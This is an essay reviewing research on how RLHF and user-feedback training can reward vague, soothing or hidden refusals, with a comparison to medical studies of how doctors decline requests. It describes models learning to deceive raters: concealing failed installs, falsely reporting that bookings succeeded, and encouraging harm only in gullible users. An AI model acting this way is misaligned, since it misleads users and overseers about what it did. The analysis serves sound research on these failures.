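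Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters who work for long periods under strain may come to reward emotionally validating responses, which would raise the scores of sympathetic refusals. More data wouldn't remove the bias, because raters working under the same conditions would lean the same way. They present this as a hypothesis and include a plan for testing it. They also note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who rank supportive replies.

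Training can favour a hidden refusal whenever raters can't see what is missing, even if they aren't biased or tired. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse RLHF when the rater sees only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages from a failed installation. A rater who sees no errors in the log and isn't suspicious enough will score the concealed failure above the visible one, so the assistant learns to conceal. They prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF in this situation selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater, given what the rater sees and believes.

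Lang and colleagues show that when the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't the best behaviour, it must have at least one of two faults. It may lead raters to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best behaviour, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may give up real value to keep raters from underestimating it, which they call overjustification. Their proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and they didn't study refusals. Still, the hidden refusal closely resembles the suppressed error message. Similarly, a refusal resembles overjustification if it contains three paragraphs of justification and mentions the phone maker's support team only in the last line, which the man never reaches.

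Reward models can also introduce errors that their raters didn't make. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) paired answers with vaguer rewrites and compared the choices of four reward models with those of people. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of these pairs, and the models picked the vague version much more often than people did. This seems to contradict the finding by Zheng and colleagues that reward models often score partial compliance lowest among refusals, especially as both studies used reward models built on the same collection of comparisons, known as Skywork. The most likely explanation is that the requests differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on research questions with nothing to refuse, while Zheng and colleagues used requests that might be harmful, and the training data may have led the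 models to score clear refusals of such requests highly. If so, hidden refusals would do best on harmless-looking requests, where a mistaken refusal is also most likely.

Candour can also lower a response's score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer came with an admission of uncertainty. In the plain refusal, the model tells the man that it can't distinguish his case from a thief's. A reward model with this bias might score the refusal lower for that admission, though nobody has tested the effect on refusals.

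Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with false beliefs. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection made agreement more common as N grew, and on the rest it made agreement rarer, as the theory predicts. They caution that the instructions used to generate the two sets may also have changed the responses' style, so part of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. That preference would still be part of the problem for refusals, because it can reward wording that only pleases.

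### Penalising the trait

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Let A(x, y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Among all models that agree no more often than the base model did, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would produce. The solution is to run the same training with the reward r − λA on prompts that contain a false belief, where

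λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the base model's average of exp(βr) over responses that agree, and m₀ is the same average over those that don't. If ordinary training wouldn't increase agreement, λ is zero and training is unchanged. Otherwise the penalty is just large enough to hold agreement at its original level. Computing λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also describes a single λ that holds agreement steady on average.

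The same algebra works if A marks hidden refusals instead. In the example at β = 1, λ is then 0.84. The hidden refusal stays at 10%, and the mean rating still rises from 0.58 to 0.70. The man's chance of safe help rises slightly from its level under the base model to 0.32, instead of falling to 0.29, because the plain refusal now gains some of the share that the bare one loses.

Penalties of this kind have some experimental support. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a small classifier to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and selected the highest-scoring of N drafts, with N up to 32. With the ordinary reward, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely as N increased,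 but with the penalty they followed it less.

Wording that only pleases is hard to distinguish from wording that helps. Fein and colleagues tried a different fix, removing the direction associated with agreement from the reward model's internal activity. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Sympathy in refusals would probably pose the same difficulty, since condolences may help one person and merely placate another. Hidden refusals are easier to detect in principle, because a response either states that something is being withheld or doesn't. But detecting them also requires establishing that something was withheld, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against any imperfect detector can teach a model to exploit its errors.

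A penalty also blocks only the trait that the developer names. At β = 3 in the example, the correction again holds the hidden refusal at 10%, but the sympathetic refusal, which the penalty doesn't cover, grows from 20% to 54%. The chance of safe help falls to 0.29, because the sympathetic refusal is the best-rated wording left and gives the man no information about where to go.

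## How far have ratings and results come apart in trained models?

The training calculations for the four refusals used invented numbers. Researchers have trained real models to earn approval, then measured both people's ratings of the output and its actual quality. They studied answers to questions, computer programs, shopping advice and bookings rather than refusals.

### When raters can't check the answer

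In the best-known early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks whose results they could check. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

They ran the story task twice, once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

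New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each story question, while ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows what changed. A false positive is a wrong output that the evaluator accepts as correct.

| Setup | Approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positives |
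|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

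The story results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found major bugs in the code. The worst one cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained on such examples can learn to sound right even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

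Chandna and colleagues reran the one of the three setups that used the Chatbot Arena reward. When they switched to a newer model and made the setup slightly more realistic, the misleading behaviour disappeared, but the model learned little of use. When they also fixed the bugs, preference training greatly improved the model's true performance, contrary to the original result.

Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the other two setups, so the programming result still stands. But its reward was based on two easy tests, which makes it weaker evidence about training on people's ratings. They also don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

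A model that must refuse is in a similar position to the model given truncated stories. It can't raise its rating by giving the man passcode instructions, just as the model in the experiment couldn't raise its rating by finding the answer in the story. Most of what it can still improve is its wording, but it can also do better honestly by telling him about the phone maker's process for relatives. The corrected experiment gives some reason to hope that a model will learn to take an honest route when there is one and raters reward it.

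*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) questions how much the ratings themselves mean. Wu asked people to compare pieces of text and then secretly swapped their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted half of the preference data behind a reward model and used the model to pick the best of several responses. Its picks were no better than random ones, but the scores it gave them kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The poor picks are unsurprising with half the data corrupted, but a developer who tracked only the scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

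Judgements of harm are also unstable. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who used such verdicts to identify mistaken refusals would get different answers depending on whose ratings they kept.

### When the consequences come later

The evaluators in the story task could have reread the story if they'd had more time, but a shopper often can't check advice until the product arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation and, as a remedy, tested collecting ratings after the consequences are known.

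In their main task, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop has three options. The chatbot can see every feature of each one, but the customer has to ask. The customer then buys one or leaves with nothing, and the researchers score the result with a utility U:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing
- U = −1 if the product lacks the required feature
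- U = (lowest price of a suitable product) / (price paid) if the product has it

If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the customer pays $1,600 for another suitable one, U is 0.625.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customers who supplied the training data. For ordinary RLHF, the simulated customer interacted with the chatbot, made a decision and then said which of two such interactions it preferred, without knowing whether the product was suitable. For the alternative, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight simulation, a language model first simulated what happened after the decision, so the customer knew whether the purchase met the requirement before stating a preference. Training used 10,000 comparisons per task.

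Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. One model, Llama 2 7B, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. On average, the customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training with hindsight simulation led to lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher utility (0.18). Liang and colleagues found the same split in chatbots trained to recommend restaurants and online courses.

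In one example, a customer asked for 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The model trained on immediate ratings replied that two of them had it, while the model trained with hindsight replied that none did. The honest reply is much like a plain refusal, because it openly tells the customer he can't have what he asked for.

Hindsight helps because an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the television, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating. The simulation doesn't have to be very good, since utility still reached 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes.

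The shopping training also affected refusals, although it did not target them. On a test of requests for private information, the original Llama 3 8B model refused 62% of the time. It refused 58% of the time after ordinary RLHF on shopping alone, and 71% after hindsight training. The drop to 58% is small, but it suggests that rewarding immediate satisfaction in one setting can change whether a model refuses in another.

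Liang and colleagues then tested the finished models with 200 people who hadn't helped to train them. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
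|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two models almost identical first ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either model. For the model trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with how well they had actually done, though for the other model they did. No one in the study used the original model, so the claim that ordinary RLHF made customers worse off than before rests on the simulations.

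People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, and someone who accepts a refusal is often in the same position. If the man gives up on the photographs, he may never find out that the phone's maker would have released them, and his rating a month later would be no better informed than his first. To test refusals with hindsight ratings, researchers would have to tell people what they had missed.

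*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark of political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, while unverified claims and true but misleading statements each rose by about 4%. All four rose substantially on a shopping benchmark. These changes were in answers rather than refusals, but a model would need the same weasel words and empty rhetoric to write a hidden refusal or an empty explanation.

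### When users supply the ratings

Developers pay raters to compare responses, but they get thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated clicks. They used KTO, a method that needs only single responses marked good or bad, not pairs. In most of their experiments, they trained Llama 3 8B and used language models to simulate the users.

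Their booking task is the closest of these experiments to a refusal. A user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. If the chatbot mentions the error, the user tends to give it a thumbs-down. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had succeeded. Other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. In these last two cases, the user has no booking and doesn't know that the chatbot failed to make one, much as with a hidden refusal.

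Williams and colleagues then tried using a second model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect. The invented refusals showed a similar shift, with the sympathetic refusal becoming more common when a penalty suppressed the hidden one.

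In another task, simulated users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on it. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to respond appropriately to the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between it and the original model.

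If refusals worked the same way, a model might give hidden or soothing refusals mainly to trusting users, and average results would look fine. The risk is lower with hired raters, because the model usually has no information about them with which to tailor its responses. It could still learn wording that sways raters in general.

None of these experiments involved real users. Williams and colleagues argue that only a few users need to give such feedback for their results to matter, and they cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. The failed replication weakens that evidence. Carroll co-led the work on user feedback and co-wrote the replication with two others, so the criticism comes from someone who takes the underlying risk seriously.

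The main case involving real users is the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update had added a reward based on users' clicks. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to reduce the harm, and began restoring the old version on April 28. Before the release, the automated evaluations and a small user trial had generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.

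OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". Within days, it added that changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data may also have contributed, and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem.

OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. It also published no measurements of what happened to users, so we can't tell from this episode how much worse off anyone was. The episode does show that a trial with real users can favour a model whose behaviour its own developer soon judges unacceptable. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over problems like this even when user trials look good.

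### Tone and substance

A developer who knows that people like warm replies might skip the ratings and train for warmth directly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the published version of the warmth study whose refusal counts appeared earlier. They had GPT‑4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts, then trained the models on the rewritten responses.

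The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of test questions. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

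Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. So the warmth probably caused the damage, not the retraining itself, though the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in other ways.

About a sixth of the conversations in the training data included refusals, which GPT‑4o also rewrote to sound warmer while preserving their content. The researchers included them partly so that the models wouldn't learn to stop refusing. On a standard set of harmful requests, the warm models refused about as often as the originals. Of these training experiments, this one came closest to changing how a model refuses without changing what it refuses. But refusals were only part of the data, and the researchers didn't compare how people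 reacted to warm and ordinary refusals or what people did afterward.

Warmth training may still weaken refusals when users try harder to get round them. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that it made models easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful output). They reduced the problem by changing the training data so that disagreeable users received warm but calming responses. The problem may therefore be partly that the usual training examples seldom show warm responses to users who argue. A developer who wanted warmer refusals could add such examples.

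*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's approval affected people. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a chatbot either endorsed the user's behaviour in a personal conflict or disapproved of it. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with the chatbot.

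Among those 800, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot were more sure of themselves afterwards, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of its responses about half a point higher, trusted it more, and were more likely to say they would use it again.

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of letters apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving responses, compared with 50% after the endorsing ones.

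The experiments measured intentions and letters, not whether friendships were repaired, and some people in the live chats may have been right to stand their ground. There was also no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from endorsement and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral responses as quiet approval, which fits the suspicion that people mistake a vague refusal for a partial answer. They didn't train the models on ratings, but their results show that people can prefer advice that makes them behave worse, which would make training on those preferences risky.

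One of the experiments, with 804 people, varied tone separately from content. Participants read either a warm, human-sounding response or a neutral, machine-like one, and in each style the response either endorsed or disapproved of the participant's behavior. Tone had no significant effect on how right people thought they were, how willing they were to make amends, or how they rated the response's quality.

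When the content stayed the same, a friendly tone didn't weaken an unwelcome message. But in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, training for a friendly tone also made the models' answers less accurate. The risk in training for warm refusals may therefore come less from the warmth than from whatever else the training changes, such as whether the model refuses or how clearly it says so.

### What carries over to refusals

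None of these experiments trained a model to change only the wording of its refusals and then measured the effect on the people refused. The tone experiment by Cheng and colleagues held a judgement fixed, but it was a judgement of someone's conduct, not a refusal of a request. A fault, rather than a decision to refuse, kept the booking chatbot from doing what users asked.

Of everything in the shopping experiments, the situation that led to trouble applies most closely to refusals. People rated each response before learning a fact that determined its usefulness, and the model could influence their expectations. Someone who has just read a refusal usually doesn't know whether help exists elsewhere, whether the stated reason is the real one, or, with a hidden refusal, that the model has refused at all. Ratings collected then are a poor way to distinguish the plain refusal from the other kinds.

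The size of the effect doesn't carry over to refusals. The shopping chatbot could invent features for every product on sale, but a model that always declines the same requests has less to mislead people about, mainly what it withheld, why, and what they could do next. Most of the training experiments also used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model might be better both at soothing people and at finding them real help.

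The shopping results also cover only the customer. Refusals are often meant to protect someone else, such as the owner of a stolen phone. A thief who is firmly refused will still be dissatisfied a month later, so even a well-informed rating from the person refused can't show whether the refusal protected anyone.

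## What does medicine show about kind refusals, patient ratings and health?

Doctors turn down requests every day, and the patients they refuse often rate them afterwards. Medical researchers have compared ways of refusing, trained doctors to communicate better, and searched patients' records to see what happened next. No one has yet studied what happens after a chatbot refuses in this way.

Much of this research concerns low-value tests, which add cost and some risk but rarely help the patient. The usual example is a scan for someone with recent back pain and no sign of serious disease. The scan seldom helps diagnosis, and it can reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to anxiety and needless treatment. Patients often want it for reassurance, but *Watchful Waiting Strategy May Reduce Low-Value Diagnostic Testing* (May, Franks and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that testing low-risk people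 does little to reassure them.

A doctor who refuses a scan is usually protecting the patient who asked for it, whereas a model's refusal often protects someone other than the user. In medicine, the person who gives the rating is usually also the one whose health is affected, so it is easier to see whether ratings and outcomes are correlated.

### How patients rate a refusal

In 2015 and 2016, researchers at a family medicine clinic in California surveyed 1,141 adults right after their appointments, covering 1,319 visits. Patients had asked for something specific, such as a drug, a test or a referral, in 867 of the visits. In about a fifth of those, they said the doctor had denied at least one request. A team led by Anthony Jerant analysed these visits in 2018 and found that patients were less satisfied after most kinds of denied request, but not after denied antibiotics.

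The exception might mean patients now agree with doctors about antibiotics, but the numbers are too small to tell. In *When Physicians Say No*, Magnan, Franks and colleagues (2020) counted 228 denials in data from the same clinic visits, and only 10 were for antibiotics. They also counted a request as denied if the patient felt the doctor had ignored it or only partly met it, so the total probably includes some misunderstandings.

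Magnan and colleagues studied which patients were more satisfied after a refusal. Patients refused by their usual doctor ranked about 12 percentile points higher on satisfaction than those refused by another doctor. They may trust a doctor they know, or expect to be able to ask again if the problem persists. But people who dislike a doctor tend to find a new one, so some of the gap may exist because the patients who stay already like their doctor. Satisfaction after a refusal was also higher among people who were happier with their lives, and lower among people who were sceptical of medicine. A doctor can't change any of this by choosing better words, and if a developer compares ratings from different groups of users, the results will partly reflect differences between the users.

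The survey didn't record what doctors said when they refused. To study this, researchers have used standardized patients, actors trained to present the same complaint and request to different doctors. In 2003 and 2004, standardized patients asked for an antidepressant in 199 visits to primary care offices in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. The doctors didn't prescribe one in 88 of those visits, and researchers analysed recordings of 84 of these refusals.

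| How the doctor declined | Visits |
|---|---|
| Took up the patient's perspective: explored the reasons for the request, referred the patient to a mental health professional, or offered a different diagnosis | 53 (63%) |
| Took a biomedical approach: prescribed a sleep aid or ordered tests | 26 (31%) |
| Rejected the request outright | 5 (6%) |

The actors were significantly more satisfied when the doctor had taken up their perspective. But the doctors chose their own approach, so those who explored the request may have been better in other ways. Five outright rejections are too few to show much about bluntness. Because the actors weren't ill, the experiment couldn't show whether any way of refusing led to better treatment.

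The approaches also differed in more than tone. A referral to a mental health professional is a route to care, and it leaves a person with depression better off than sympathy alone. *Media, messages, and medication* describes three common strategies for refusing a medicine, all of which give the patient something in its place. A doctor can offer another explanation or treatment, for example by attributing fatigue to stress at work and suggesting regular exercise. A doctor can also propose trying something else first, and agree to switch to the patient's choice if there is no improvement by a set date. Or the doctor can promise to stay in touch, perhaps by phoning on Thursday morning. Patients may like these refusals because they recognise better care.

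Guidance from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) warns that a tentative or equivocal refusal undermines the patient's confidence, prolongs the visit and leaves both sides dissatisfied. This advice rests on clinical experience, not an experiment, but it contrasts sharply with the high ratings that Zheng and colleagues found for partial compliance. The setting may explain the difference, because a patient who wants a prescription finds out before leaving whether there is one, while a chatbot's user may never find out what the response left out.

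Patients don't always mind a refusal. Ekblad (2023), in the editorial *How should a general practitioner say no to a patient?*, describes interviews in Norway about how general practitioners avoid unnecessary scans. Their strategies included waiting, suggesting an alternative, appealing to another professional's authority and simply declining. Patients reported being satisfied with all of these strategies, even when the doctor declined the request. Ekblad suspects that patients' ratings mostly reflect how the conversation went, not the quality of the care. He recalls a hospital colleague who struggled to decline unnecessary tests and said he would rather be a good doctor than an empathetic one. Ekblad replies that a doctor can be both, which is surely right, but patients' ratings would show only whether the doctor was empathetic.

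### Two trials of communication training

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led two randomized trials of whether better communication would help doctors avoid low-value tests. The first, published in 2016, involved 61 residents (doctors still training in a specialty). Each saw an actor playing a man with back pain who wanted an MRI and another playing a woman at low risk of fractures who wanted a bone density scan.

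In the training group, the actor then stepped out of the role and gave the resident feedback on ways to respond without ordering the test, such as reassuring patients with specific findings from their history and examination, explaining that the test's risks outweighed its benefits, and suggesting that they wait and see. The other group got only an email with guidelines on when the tests were appropriate, according to the *Results Summary* from the trial's funder, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI).

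Over the following months, actors made 155 unannounced visits to the residents and again asked for low-value tests. They also asked for a brain scan after a recent headache, a request the training hadn't covered. The trained residents ordered the requested test in 27.3% of visits and the untrained ones in 25.6%. The actors still gave the trained residents higher satisfaction ratings, averaging 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.8 for the untrained ones, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Curriculum for patient-centered counseling not linked to reduced low-value testing*.

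Two problems weaken this trial as evidence that ratings can rise while decisions stay the same. First, it fell short of the 190 visits the researchers had planned and was too small to rule out a real change in test orders. The confidence interval ran from about half the odds of ordering a test to more than twice the odds. Second, recordings of the visits showed no difference in how patient-centred the two groups were or in how often they used the techniques from the training. Either the actors responded to something the researchers didn't measure, or the difference in satisfaction arose by chance.

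The second trial followed more real patients for longer. Fenton, Cipri and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Patient Communication and Low-Value Spinal Imaging*, randomly assigned 57 clinicians at 10 clinics to training or no training, and analysed results for 53 of them. Clinicians in the training group each had three 20-minute sessions over about six months. In each session, an actor played a patient with back pain for 10 to 12 minutes, then gave feedback on three steps: building trust, conveying empathy, and expressing optimism while recommending a plan without a scan.

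About nine months after the clinicians joined the trial, actors visited both groups, and coders who didn't know which clinicians had been trained scored the transcripts. The trained clinicians averaged 10.5 for empathy on a scale from 3 to 15, and the others averaged 6.9, a difference of 1.16 standard deviations. But patients' records showed no difference in scans, and routine patient surveys showed no difference in ratings.

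| | First trial (2016) | Second trial (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication with actors | No difference in recordings | Empathy 1.16 standard deviations higher after training |
| Ratings | From actors: 8.5 trained, 7.8 untrained, out of 10 | From real patients: 88.6 trained, 88.8 untrained, out of 100 |
| Low-value tests | Ordered in 27.3% of visits trained, 25.6% untrained | Scan within 90 days of 15.7% of visits trained, 17.3% untrained |

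The scan figures cover 2,540 visits for back pain. The trained clinicians had already been ordering slightly fewer scans before the trial, and once Fenton and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated effect of training was exactly zero. The patient ratings cover nearly 15,000 visits, enough to detect even a small improvement.

The trained clinicians said in a survey that they now advised waiting more often and felt more confident doing so, and they rated the training highly. The programme would have seemed a success if judged by the clinicians' opinions or their empathy scores.

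It's unclear whether the clinicians were any kinder to their real patients. They knew when the actors were coming and may have shown more empathy only for those visits. If so, the patient ratings stayed flat because the training didn't carry over into ordinary work, and they aren't evidence of how patients respond to empathy. A developer faces a similar problem when a model words its refusals well on test prompts that don't resemble what users write.

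The training changed the clinicians' manner with the actors but barely changed their advice. Both groups scored 4.9 out of 5 for recommending conservative treatment and 4.4 for telling the patient to wait and see. The clinicians were already giving the right advice, so the training had little to improve. They also ordered scans at a lower rate than Fenton and colleagues had expected, and the researchers suggest that training might do more for clinicians who order many scans.

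Neither trial closely matches tuning a model's refusals. The researchers changed the doctors' training and left them free to order the test or not, whereas a developer can fix the decision and change only the wording. The trials show that training in empathy and counselling didn't lead doctors to refuse more often. The researchers didn't compare the health of patients who received different refusals, so the trials don't show whether patients do better after a kind refusal than after a curt one. Most of the patients who returned surveys in the second trial had probably not been refused anything.

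Fenton and colleagues mention a slightly longer programme for cancer specialists that had a similar result. It made their communication more patient-centred but didn't change how much health care the patients used. To reduce unnecessary scans, they suggest that software prompts at the moment of ordering, or limits on what insurers pay for, may work better. Both act directly on the decision to order a scan rather than on the doctor's manner.

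Communication training has changed doctors' decisions elsewhere. In a Dutch trial that Jochen Cals and colleagues published in 2009, doctors trained in communication skills prescribed antibiotics to 27% of patients with lower respiratory infections, compared with 54% for untrained doctors. Patients in the two groups recovered about equally well and were about equally satisfied. Because the untrained doctors prescribed so often, there was far more unnecessary treatment to cut than in either of Fenton's trials.

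### Advising patients to wait

After the first trial failed to change test orders, May and colleagues reviewed its 155 recorded visits to see what doctors had said when they refused a test. Doctors advised watchful waiting, which means holding off on the test and reconsidering if the symptoms persist, in 88% of the visits that ended without a test order and 12% of those that ended with one. After adjustment, this advice was associated with a test-order rate about 39 percentage points lower.

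The comparison isn't evidence that the advice persuades patients or doctors. Advice counted as watchful waiting only if the doctor recommended against having the test now and offered to reconsider later. A doctor who has decided against a test will recommend against it, so the advice overlaps with the decision it is supposed to explain. The actors also had instructions to give way if the doctor kept declining, so these visits can't show whether real patients would have accepted the advice.

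May and colleagues also found that doctors reassured patients in almost every visit, whether or not they ordered the test. Their scores for patient-centred communication, which covered how well they explored the patient's experience and looked for common ground, were nearly identical, at 44.2 out of 100 with a test order and 43.6 without. Doctors who refused were more likely to explain that the risks outweighed the benefits, but this explanation no longer predicted the decision once the analysis accounted for advice to wait. Considerate doctors were apparently no more or less likely than others to order an unnecessary test.

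May and colleagues describe a randomized trial in the Netherlands in which doctors put off blood tests for four weeks when patients had unexplained complaints. These doctors ordered fewer tests, and their patients were no less satisfied and no more anxious. The trial changed the decision itself, or at least its timing, and patients seem to have been no worse off.

*Facilitators and barriers to deferring imaging for acute low back pain* (2025) reports on focus groups in which researchers and 30 patients discussed possible wordings for messages that defer a scan. The messages expressed confidence that the pain would improve, explained the limits and drawbacks of an early scan, and offered a scan later if the pain got worse or didn't go away. May and colleagues suggest that an offer like this preserves the patient's sense of control, whereas reassurance alone can feel dismissive.

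This is a refusal with a condition, and the condition has to be real. A doctor who says "not yet" can order the scan next month, but a model that won't explain how to bypass a passcode still won't next month, so the same wording would give the man false hope. For some requests, a model could honestly say what would change its answer, such as more detail about the purpose, and the medical evidence gives a modest reason to do so.

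### Excuses that work

Doctors can also get patients to drop a request by misleading them. In *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 doctors at community health centres in two Chinese provinces. The doctors most often tried to dissuade the patient by explaining that the drug wasn't needed and describing its risks. They sometimes refused without much explanation or sent the patient elsewhere.

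One doctor admitted to telling patients that a drug was "out of stock", and said this wasn't very appropriate but that he had few choices in a crowded clinic. Others exaggerated side effects. When a man with a sore throat asked for an intravenous drip, one of these doctors told him that the fluid would age his blood vessels and might block them. The man "was scared and gave up". This refusal was a complete success by the definition of acceptance used for chatbots, and the immediate result may even have been good for him, since the drip was unnecessary. But he left with a false belief about his blood vessels, which could make him reluctant to accept a drip he needs one day.

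A true reason can leave the patient just as uninformed. One doctor said he often succeeded by explaining that the clinic would fine him for prescribing the drug. His older patients withdrew the request because they didn't want to get him into trouble, but they still didn't understand what was wrong with taking the drug. Presumably nothing would stop them from asking for it at a pharmacy, so they might take it even though the doctor had recorded the request as settled. Some doctors even suggested trying a pharmacy, while conceding that most were run for profit and couldn't give good advice.

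These are the doctors' own accounts, and Xu and colleagues didn't interview the patients or check what they took. But a count of accepted refusals wouldn't distinguish patients who understood the risk from those who were frightened, loyal to their doctor or convinced that the medicine was out of stock. Such a count also can't settle the ethical question of whether a doctor may ever give a false reason for a patient's benefit.

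The same doctors had all at some point prescribed drugs they thought unnecessary, most often because they feared damaging their relationship with the patient. Some worried about complaints, which take time to answer. One gave in after a patient cried and threw things at her. They said they held firm more often on antibiotics and opioids than on drugs they regarded as harmless. Training a model on approval ratings could produce a similar pattern, with firm refusals where a separate rule applies and concessions elsewhere.

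### Do satisfied patients live longer?

Rewarding doctors for satisfying patients resembles training on ratings more closely than anything in the interviews does. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) cite research finding that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide services of doubtful value, including advanced scans for recent back pain. Their own study examined whether satisfied patients were healthier.

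The researchers used a US national survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Respondents rated their care from 0 to 10 and answered four questions about how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers divided respondents into four groups by satisfaction and compared their use of health care in the following year. For 36,428 people, they could also check death records over an average of 3.9 years.

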